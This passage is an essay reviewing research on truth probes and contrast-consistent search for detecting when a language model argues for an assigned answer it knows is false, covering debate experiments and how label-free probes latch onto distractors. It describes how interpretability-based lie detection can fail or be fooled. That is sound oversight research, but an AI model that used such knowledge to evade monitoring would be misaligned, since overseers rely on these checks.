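# What truth directions measure in language models told to argue for an assigned answer

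## Assigned answers, probes and the question of what a model knew

A truth direction is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. The model computes a long list of numbers at every word, and on simple factual statements a weighted sum of those numbers is high when the statement is true and low when it is false. Researchers would like to use this score to check what a model says against what it knows. If a model argues that Sydney is the capital of Australia while the score is still higher for Canberra, that looks like evidence that the model knew its claim was false, but this depends on what the score measures. Researchers usually find the direction using plain statements that nobody told the model to defend. When a model is told to defend a statement, the score could follow other things, such as the instruction itself, the character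 the model plays, or how natural the sentence sounds after a page of argument.

### Why experimenters assign answers

The instruction to argue for an assigned answer comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two copies of a system defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. The original experiment used only images of handwritten digits.

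*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a realistic task with human debaters. Both debaters had read a science fiction story and the judge had not. The researchers randomly assigned one debater the right answer to a comprehension question and the other a wrong one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Consultancy imitates the worst case of training on human ratings, in which a rater who cannot tell true outputs from false ones rewards whatever sounds true.

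When language models took the expert role, the assigned answer was written into the prompt. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave each model the story, the question and both candidate answers, then asked it to argue for whichever answer the template filled in. In the consultant prompt, they also told the model to restate its position before each argument and to remind itself "how it is important not to concede to the other side". They ran each question with both assignments, so the same model defended the right answer in one consultancy and the wrong answer in another.

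Assigning a model its answer, rather than letting it choose, seems natural if the system may be scheming and knows more than its overseer. Roger grants this in *Open consultancy*, but argues that free choice can work if developers train the system to be as convincing as possible. Experimenters also have a simpler reason to assign answers, because current models choose the correct side too often. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when free to choose, argued for the correct answer on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. A judge who believed everything would score very well on that sample without providing any oversight, but would score only 50% if the answers were assigned at random. Assignment therefore provides the untruthful agent that the experiment needs, assuming, as Pallavi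 Sudhir and colleagues state, that current models can simulate aligned and misaligned behaviour "reasonably well".

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. In their design, one model proposes its own answer and a critic agrees or disagrees. Debate still beat consultancy for three of five pairings of models. Forced advocacy remains common, and some of it is stricter than before. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, required Claude Opus 4.5 to keep to one coherent story about the world, because they expected models trained for truthfulness to drift towards a shared position otherwise. A debater with a false claim about American policy on supersonic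 aviation had to argue throughout as though supersonic aircraft had never existed. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after these debates and did not improve after consultancies.

### What the assignment leaves open

An experimenter who assigns answers knows what the model argued for and whether it was wrong, but can't tell from this whether the model knew it was wrong. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that a speaker who defends a false claim is lying only if they believe it is false. A debater that believes the wrong answer could argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the truth, without the supposed handicap of having to lie. They therefore measured the models' views first, putting 300 moral and other contested questions to four models, five times each, and keeping the 145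 on which every model held its position under rewording. Models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for the side they already held, although a second model, comparing arguments in pairs, rated the ones that went against the writer's own view as better.

For factual questions, the obvious stand-in for a model's prior view is its *own answer*, the one it gives when it has no side to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used this to work out which side Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen. Its own answer was correct on 88% of questions about a supplied article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. Each question had two options, so on 12% to 29% of questions, depending on the type, a model assigned the wrong answer was defending the one it would have picked anyway. Counting every argument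 for a wrong answer as a lie would misclassify those cases. The opposite problem arises when the model is assigned the right answer on the same questions, because it then argues for the truth against its own view.

An overseer needs to know whether a model is mistaken or is arguing against what it knows, because the remedies differ. A mistaken model has no better answer to give, but a model that argues against what it knows has information that the judge lacks and that someone might be able to extract. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as finding patterns in a network's activations that point to the truth even when its output is misleading. Asking the model a neutral question helps only partly, because that tests it in a different conversation, whereas an overseer can read its activations while it is arguing.

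### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token it computes a vector **x**, typically several thousand numbers long. These vectors are its *activations*. A *linear probe* turns one of them into a score:

score = **w**·**x** + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The weights **w** define a direction in the space of activations, and the constant b shifts every score by the same amount. When **w** separates true from false statements, it is a *truth direction*.

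There are two common ways to find **w** from a set of statements labelled y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false. Logistic regression converts each score to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and chooses **w** and b to make the total of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of class means needs no optimisation: average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract, so that **w** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₀.

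Difference-of-means and logistic regression probes can disagree, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. Suppose truth moves activations along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature moves them along (0.6, 0.8) and varies a great deal. The unrelated feature averages out in the difference of means, leaving (1, 0). Logistic regression is fitted to separate the classes as cleanly as possible, so it tilts towards (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the unrelated feature's direction, so the feature's variation doesn't affect the probe's output. The tilted probe can classify that data better even though it doesn't point along the direction in which truth varies. (For normally distributed classes with a shared covariance matrix Σ, the logistic direction is exactly Σ⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀), up to scale.) If the other feature is correlated with truth in the fitting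 data, both methods include it in the probe.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If two true statements score 2.0 and 0.5 and two false ones score 1.0 and −1.0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Flipping the sign of every score changes the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.25. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) stresses the general rule that reversing the scores turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. A probe with an AUROC near 0 therefore separates true from false statements very well, but gives the false ones higher scores.

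AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance at a strict threshold. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction on the model Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged, as a *frozen* probe, inside 15 fine-tuned models. The median AUROC on 200 new statements was 0.96, but at a threshold that only 1% of false statements passed, the median share of true statements that passed was one half.

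### How Marks and Tegmark fitted a truth direction

Much of the current practice goes back to Marks and Tegmark's work on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and chose facts that the models very likely knew. To find out where in the model to look, they used two prompts that asked for a verdict on the same statement, which was false for Chicago and true for Toronto. They copied activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt, one position at a time. Some of the activations that most changed the verdict were at the statement's last word and the full stop. They therefore fitted their probes to the activations at the full stop, after subtracting each dataset's average.

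The resulting directions generalized across topics. In the two larger models, probes fitted on number comparisons ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the directions to the activations of false statements also shifted its verdicts toward true. A difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations closed 85% of the gap between the model's typical verdicts on false and true statements. The logistic-regression direction from the same data closed 33%, although the two kinds of probe classified about equally well.

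Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes merely detected probable text. For the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model gave the statement. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a high probability. Probes fitted on likely and unlikely text fell below chance on datasets where the correlation was negative, which is good evidence that the models represent something beyond plausibility. The paper acknowledges that this evidence does not separate truth from what people commonly believe. It also treats compliance as a different notion, since a model that names the wrong country because the user asked for a wrong answer is following instructions. That is a sensible way to define the subject, but it excludes the case that debate and consultancy create.

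Later work suggests why truth directions exist. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of subsequent text. If real models acquire truth directions in a similar way, the direction partly serves to predict what kind of text follows, and it is far from obvious how it behaves in a text that defends a falsehood.

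### One question, six readings

Take the question "Which city is the capital of Australia, Canberra or Sydney?" Asked neutrally, the model answers Canberra. Asked separately whether "Sydney" would be correct, it says no; that verdict is its *self-judgement*. Now a prompt in the style of Khan and colleagues tells it to persuade a judge that the answer is Sydney, and it writes its argument. The experimenter then makes two copies of the transcript, adds "The capital of Australia is Canberra." to one and "The capital of Australia is Sydney." to the other, and reads the probe at each full stop. The quantity of interest is the gap:

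gap = score(Canberra) − score(Sydney) = **w**·(**x**_Canberra − **x**_Sydney)

The constant b cancels, and so does any shift that the conversation adds equally to both scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found such a shift when it took a probe fitted on raw text and tested it in a chat format. The direction carried over but the baseline moved, so the paper reported gaps between scores instead of absolute values.

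Suppose the gap is positive when nobody has assigned a side. How it changes when the model is told to argue for Sydney depends on what the probe measures, and there are at least six candidates. The probe could measure *external truth*, which is the fact about Australia, or the model's *own judgement* of that fact. It could measure the *role's position*, which is what the advocate the model is playing would hold to be true. It could also measure only the *assigned answer*, since a prompt can dictate an answer without supplying anyone who believes it. A fifth candidate is *confidence or plausibility*, meaning how sure the model is or how expected the sentence is at that point. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The sixth is *salience*, which is how strongly a feature stands out in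 the activations, whatever it means. Salience is a particular worry for contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels.

| What the score measures | Neutral question | Told to argue for Sydney | A change that would help to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External truth | Canberra higher | Canberra higher | Use a question the model gets wrong: the correct answer still scores higher |
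| The model's own judgement | Canberra higher | Canberra higher | Use a question the model gets wrong: its wrong answer scores higher |
| The role's position | Canberra higher, with no special role in play | Sydney higher if the advocate believes the case; Canberra higher if the advocate privately knows better | Change what the character believes and keep the assignment |
| The assigned answer | Canberra higher, because the task calls for the correct answer | Sydney higher | Dictate the answer "Sydney" with no character to play |
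| Confidence or plausibility | Canberra higher, by more the surer the model is | Smaller gap, or Sydney higher once the argument makes it the expected ending | Vary the difficulty of the question, or the text before the statement |
| Salience | Depends on which feature stands out | Depends on which feature stands out | Change an irrelevant detail, such as which answer the prompt lists first |

A positive gap under the Sydney instruction would count against the assigned-answer reading. It would also count against the reading that the direction tracks a role's position, if that position includes sincere belief in Sydney. It would not show whether the direction tracks truth or the model's own judgement, because the two agree on every question the model gets right. It also would not establish belief, because on most accounts belief also depends on what the model does with the information.

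A negative gap is just as easy to over-interpret. It might mean that playing the role has led the model to represent Sydney as the capital. It might equally mean that the probe was tracking the called-for answer from the start, which the neutral question couldn't reveal because its called-for answer was also the correct one. Even if gaps turned negative so consistently across many questions that the AUROC fell to 0, a reader who knew about the reversal could still recover every correct answer by flipping the sign.

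## Why label-free search finds the most prominent feature

The case for reading a probe's score as salience rests mostly on one method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues designed it to find a truth direction without labelled statements (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022). People can only label what they know themselves, so a probe fitted on their labels may pick up what people believe rather than what the model knows. CCS instead uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question, so whatever represents truth in the activations should take opposite values for the two. A great many other features can also behave this way, including the answer that a prompt tells a model to defend, though Burns and colleagues expected few to.

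### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from a list of yes–no questions without answers and turns each one into a *contrast pair*, two copies that differ only in the answer added at the end. One such pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). For film reviews the two endings can be "positive" and "negative". The researcher runs both copies through the model and records the activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

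The two copies differ in their last word, and also in that one is true and the other false. A search for differences could easily stop at the last word, so Burns and colleagues try to remove it first. They average the activations of all the "Yes" copies, giving **μ**⁺, and of all the "No" copies, giving **μ**⁻, and subtract:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − **μ**⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − **μ**⁻

This step removes anything that is the same in every "Yes" copy. Truth remains as long as "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

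A linear probe with weights **θ** and constant b then scores each activation vector, and the logistic function σ converts the score to a probability, as in logistic regression:

p(x) = σ(**θ**·φ̃(x) + b)

Training adjusts **θ** and b to make the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions, as small as possible:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

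The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalizes this solution by adding 0.25 to the loss when both probabilities are 0.5.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". This gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss for this question is 0.05. CCS averages the two estimates to 0.85 and predicts "yes" because the average is above 0.5.

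That last step assumes that a high output means "true", but the loss doesn't guarantee this. A probe that gives high outputs to false statements can be just as consistent and confident. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe twice, reading high outputs first as "true" and then as "false", and reported the higher accuracy, so no CCS probe can score below 50%. They also outlined a way to choose between the two readings without labels, using conjunctions of statements, but their reported accuracies don't rely on it.

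"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of contrast-consistent search (CCS), a label-free method, on ten datasets and six models. The averages exclude one model because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for favouring one answer, and it was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Logistic regression, which uses labels, reached 83.7%.

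One of their tests comes close to having a model argue for a wrong answer. They put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt to lead the model into giving wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS stayed about the same, at 82.1% without the misleading prefix and 83.8% with it. This is good evidence that the correct answers stayed readable, but much weaker evidence that the probe tracked truth rather than the answer the prefix called for. A probe that tracked "the answer that fits this prefix" would choose the wrong answer every time, and taking the better score from the two ways of labeling its outputs would turn 0% accuracy into 100%.

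### What consistency cannot rule out

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems about the CCS loss. The first shows that a probe can achieve the best possible loss with answers that reproduce any feature h, however arbitrary, that gives each question q a value of 0 or 1. Such a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). These outputs always sum to one, so the consistency term is zero, and one of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero as well.

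For example, let h be 1 when the question contains a digit. "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" contains digits, so the probe outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" and answers yes. "Are cats mammals?" contains none, so the probe outputs 0 and 1 and answers no. Both answers are wrong, but the loss is zero for each. The probe also answers no to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", which happens to be right. This digit detector has a lower loss than the probe that gave 0.9 and 0.2 and correctly answered that cats are mammals.

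The logistic function σ never reaches 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. For any probe p and any set of answers g, there is a probe that gives exactly the answers in g and has the same loss as p. It keeps p's outputs where p already gives the answer in g. Elsewhere, it replaces each output with one minus that output, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8.

This second proof needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while their mirror image, 0.1 and 0.8, gives 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this asymmetry. In their symmetrised version, the confidence term is the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), so both pairs give a loss of 0.02. They also used this version in their experiments.

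Neither theorem shows which probe will result from training. A linear probe can only use features that the model represents along some direction, and there may well be no direction that separates questions with digits from questions without them in the required way. If truth were the only feature with a suitable direction, CCS would work despite the theorems. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. But the theorems remove the original argument for trusting the method, since a low loss is no longer a reason to think that a probe has found truth. Whether a probe has found truth depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

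The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. Let x be a statement and P any property that it might have, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

This holds for every P, because the two descriptions are exact opposites. A probe could therefore detect "true and commonly believed" and still be perfectly consistent. Requiring the outputs to obey all the other laws of probability would exclude some properties but still leave many besides truth. I find the "commonly believed" example more worrying than the digit detector, because representing what people commonly believe would clearly help a model predict human text.

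Their experiments used Meta's LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They first trained probes on labelled statements, almost none of which contained a negation, and tested them on new statements made by inserting "not" or "doesn't". Five of six probes did worse than chance on the negated statements. Adding one set of labelled negations to the training data improved the results less than they expected. They then trained CCS probes on pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. The linear probes reached a low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but were only 53% to 56% accurate. Some non-linear probes had learned only which sentence of the pair contained the negation, even though normalisation was supposed to hide this.

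These results confirm that a low loss doesn't guarantee a truth direction, but they don't show that CCS generally fails on simple facts. Levinstein and Herrmann took activations only from the last layer and two others close to it. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) used a middle layer of a smaller LLaMA-2 model, and CCS classified statements about cities with 99% accuracy. The choice of layer matters, and a researcher without labels has no obvious way to make it.

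Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that the outputs of a CCS probe are not the model's degrees of belief. If a model were 60% sure of an answer, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 would represent this faithfully but give a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would give a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes every output towards 0 or 1, however unsure the model is.

### Why prominence decides

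Many features could satisfy the loss, so something else must determine which one training finds. A much simpler method that Burns and colleagues included for comparison gives part of the answer. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) vary most, then classified each question by which side of zero it fell on along that direction. This method has no consistency term, but Emmons (2023) pointed out that it was about 97% as accurate as CCS in the original results, which suggests that most of CCS's accuracy comes from building contrast pairs. In their own experiments, Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

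The similarity is not a coincidence. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why with a short calculation. Let X and Y be the positions of the two copies along some direction. Normalisation makes their averages zero, so the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the copies lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is large when they lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. PCA chooses the direction with the largest variance, so it favours much the same directions as CCS. Both favour salient features, which here means features that produce a big difference between the copies.

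Schouten and Bloem tested the two terms of the loss separately on five datasets. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. The confidence term was meant only to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but accuracy didn't recover when they replaced it with other ways of blocking that solution. Their explanation is that the confidence term steers the search towards prominent features, because confident outputs require activations far from zero, and for weights of a fixed length these occur along directions of high variance.

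CCS can succeed where PCA fails. At the full stop after the answer, Schouten and Bloem found three datasets on which PCA was close to chance, at 51% to 56%, while CCS scored above 90%. On these datasets, the largest source of variation had little to do with the contrast, and the consistency requirement helped CCS avoid it. This requirement doesn't help CCS avoid a prominent feature that also takes opposite values in the two copies.

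### Planted words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues set out to create such features. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and used logistic regression with labels to check whether the correct answers were readable at all.

Their first experiment used film reviews, with contrast pairs ending in "positive" and "negative". They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS, PCA and a clustering method at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and clustering separated Banana from Shed instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. Other CCS probes found neither the sentiment nor the added word, although the probes differed only in their random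 starting weights.

It isn't obvious how this can happen. Both copies of a review end with the same word, so a plain banana detector would give them the same output and would violate consistency. The probe must respond to the combination of the label and the word. Write +1 for "positive" and for "Banana", −1 for "negative" and for "Shed", and multiply:

| Word at the end | Copy with "positive" | Copy with "negative" |
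|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

Each row contains opposite values, as the loss requires. Each column averages to zero, so subtracting the separate averages of the "positive" and "negative" copies changes nothing. A probe that follows this combination answers "positive" for every Banana review and "negative" for every Shed review. This works only if the model represents the combination along its own direction. Laurito and colleagues, who give a more general version of this derivation, cite earlier evidence that models do so for some pairs of features.

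Results on other datasets also support the salience explanation. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, the correct choice was more prominent than the planted word in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA found the correct choice. On the same task with T5, logistic regression could solve it but every label-free method was at chance, apparently because the correct choice didn't stand out enough in the activations.

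The second experiment is closer to debate. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then by the question "What do you think?" One copy of the prompt ended with the answer "I think it is positive" and the other with "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment at every layer that Farquhar and colleagues examined.

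The instruction-tuned model was less affected by Alice's opinion. A single mention had too little effect to show clearly, so the researchers used five, adding sentences such as "She is sure you also think it is positive." The same pattern then appeared, but the CCS probes were still split, with some following Alice and others the review. They suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. The result may therefore apply less strongly to the systems that take part in debates, which are instruction-tuned. Chinchilla and the original T5 were not trained to answer as one particular assistant, and it is debatable whether such models have opinions of their own that could compete with Alice's.

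Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may not track what Alice believes. It might only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match, which needs no representation of Alice. It might also detect which ending is more likely, since everyone in the prompt copies Alice and agreement with her is therefore the more plausible continuation. The experiment shows that the probe isn't following the sentiment of the review, but it doesn't show whether the probe is following a character's position, a matching word or a plausible continuation.

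Their third experiment removed the matching word. Alice now chose between two topics for a text. In the prompt, she dislikes capitalism and avoids naming companies, so she answers the other examples correctly except when the topic is a company. The researchers tested whether probes would give her expected answer on a new text that she had not yet answered. They chose the sign using only texts on other topics, so that this choice would not hide the effect. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but performed well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct answer.

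This is better evidence that a probe can pick up a character's implied position, but it is also the least robust result. The instruction-tuned T5 model showed no such effect. Laurito and colleagues could not replicate it on three other models, where standard CCS was highly accurate whether or not the prompt included Alice's politics.

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues did not plant a feature. They applied the methods to TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, using three reasonable prompts. The first only asked whether an answer was true. The second added instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. Both longer prompts gave clearly higher accuracy than the plain one on Chinchilla, but the differences were less systematic on the other two models.

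Laurito and colleagues later repeated the comparison with different questions on Mistral-7B, a newer model. PCA's accuracy rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 79% with either of the others, but logistic regression scored 81% with all three. Because the correct answers were equally readable with every prompt, it is less likely that the longer prompts help by making the model think more carefully about the question. The wording seems to have changed how prominent the correct answers were. Laurito and colleagues instead think that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge it brings out. Under either interpretation, a researcher without labels would not know which prompt to trust.

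### What the repairs fix

Burns argued that a model may have several features that look like truth, but probably only a few, so a researcher could list them and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so further consistency requirements wouldn't exclude them.

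Laurito and colleagues introduced cluster normalisation to remove the distractions before the search begins. It changes only the subtraction step. The method first averages the activations of the two copies in each pair, which cancels whatever is opposite in them, including truth, and keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages, and each group is normalised separately. In the table above, this means subtracting the average of each cell instead of each column. Every Banana review with "positive" has the value +1, so subtracting the cell's average removes the distraction, while truth remains because it varies within the cell.

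On Mistral-7B with random words added to the prompts, this raised CCS's accuracy from 53% to 77% and PCA's from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression reached 94%. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA barely changed, from 68% to 69%. Standard CCS had behaved differently on this model than on Chinchilla. Most of its probes fell to chance on the reviews, and only a few followed Alice. Across the other models Laurito and colleagues tested, her opinion was often a distraction, but a weaker one than Farquhar and colleagues had found.

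Cluster normalisation deals with a distracting feature that divides the questions into clear groups, but it didn't change the effect of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues also state that it doesn't distinguish between what a model knows and what it represents a simulated character as knowing.

Schouten and Bloem took a different approach and replaced the training procedure. Their method looks for the direction **n** that makes the following sum over all pairs as large as possible, with the length of **n** fixed:

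−Σ (**n**·φ̃(x⁺)) (**n**·φ̃(x⁻))

Each product is negative when the two copies lie on opposite sides of zero, so the sum is large in magnitude when this happens consistently and by a wide margin. The exact solution is a ranked list of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly it separates the pairs, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the data probably isolate a single feature, but if several are similar, several directions separate the pairs about equally well.

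Schouten and Bloem found that CCS usually scored near chance on COPA, a dataset that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The top direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, because the two options often differ in pleasantness too. The second direction predicted the correct option with 70% accuracy. Here the list of candidates was short and contained something close to truth, much as Burns had hoped. But Schouten and Bloem had to identify the directions by reading examples and checking them against labels, because the method finds competing features without identifying which one is truth.

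Normalisation can also remove truth. If "Yes" is the right answer to every question, truth is the same in every "Yes" copy, so subtracting the average removes it. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS depends on a balance of true and false answers in its training questions, even though it is supposed to need no labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that CCS did much worse when all the mathematical solutions in its training set were correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when all of them were incorrect. They call the second result surprising, since truth should disappear in that case too.

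Some newer work measures consistency without trying to repair the search. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained CCS probes on matched safe and harmful statements in 16 models and checked whether agreeing with one went together with rejecting the other. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in the models that had separated the statements well, which suggests that those probes depended on the meaning of the negation and not just on the presence of an extra word. This addresses one of Levinstein and Herrmann's worries, but it doesn't show that the probes found truth, because a model could separate harmful from safe statements just as consistently without judging whether either is true.

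*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a label-free method that does not use probes. It searches for a set of labels that the model rates as logically consistent and can easily predict from one another. On TruthfulQA it reached 90.9%, compared with 63% for CCS with the best layer and sign. On a set of school mathematics problems it reached 77%, compared with 67% for CCS. These are large improvements on ordinary benchmarks, where truth may well be the most prominent feature.

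Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which truth isn't the most prominent feature. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, without instruction tuning, pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. On statements by politicians, the methods were supposed to identify factual correctness, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better.

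The tested methods included prompting with labels the model had generated itself and a probe fitted on labelled number comparisons. Combining many probes, or combining CCS with the labelled comparisons, helped in some cases, but no method did well in all of them. So labels on an easy task don't reliably fix the problem on a harder one.

### An assigned answer works like Alice's opinion

In a debate or consultancy, the assigned answer takes the place of Alice's opinion in the prompt. An experimenter might list two options, A and B, for each question, tell the model which one to defend, and build contrast pairs that end in "A" and "B". If "defend A" and "defend B" replace "Banana" and "Shed" in the table, the values are still +1 when the ending matches the assignment and −1 when it doesn't. They are opposite within each pair, and standard normalisation doesn't remove them. A probe that follows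 them has a very low loss whatever the correct answers are.

This feature is likely to be prominent. Alice's opinion appeared once in most of the experiments, and repeating it was enough to affect the instruction-tuned model. An advocate's prompt names the assigned answer, and the argument repeatedly refers to it, as Khan and colleagues' consultant prompt required. None of the experiments with Alice asked the model to argue for anything, so the size of the effect in a real debate is unknown.

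If CCS, trained on such transcripts, favours Sydney over Canberra, it may therefore have found nothing more than the match between two words.

The experimenter knows which answer was assigned to each question, whereas distractions in ordinary data might be hidden. The questions can therefore be divided by assigned option and normalised separately, without a clustering algorithm. Within the group told to defend A, every copy ending in "A" matches the assignment, so subtracting the group's average removes the effect of that match. The difference between true and false answers remains if A is correct for some of those questions and not for others. However, this normalisation also removes much of what someone might want to measure, such as a general shift towards the assigned side.

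The method fails if the experimenter assigns only wrong answers, which is tempting in a study of lying. The copy that matches the assignment is then always false, so subtracting the group's average removes truth along with the match. Omitting the separate groups doesn't help, because a probe that tracks only the assignment would be wrong about every question and so would have perfect accuracy once its sign was flipped.

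## Why a probe fitted on honest answers may read the assigned answer

Labeling each statement as true or false avoids the problem of unguided search, because the probe is fitted to whatever separates the two groups, even if other features stand out more. But researchers usually collect these labels where the model is supposed to answer honestly, so the true answer is also the assigned one. A probe fitted on such data could have learned to detect either. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two candidate labels "perfect aliasing" and shows that it can make a model seem to no longer represent the truth when a different probe still detects it.

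### Two names for the same labels

Suppose two researchers fit probes on activations from the same hundred neutral questions, each with two possible answers. One labels each question by whether the first option is correct, and the other by whether the first option is the assigned answer, meaning the one the task calls for. The task calls for correct answers, so the two sets of labels are identical. Logistic regression uses only the activations and the labels, so both researchers get the same weights and the same constant. Testing on more neutral questions can't show whether the result should be called a truth probe or an assigned-answer probe, because the labels agree on those questions too.

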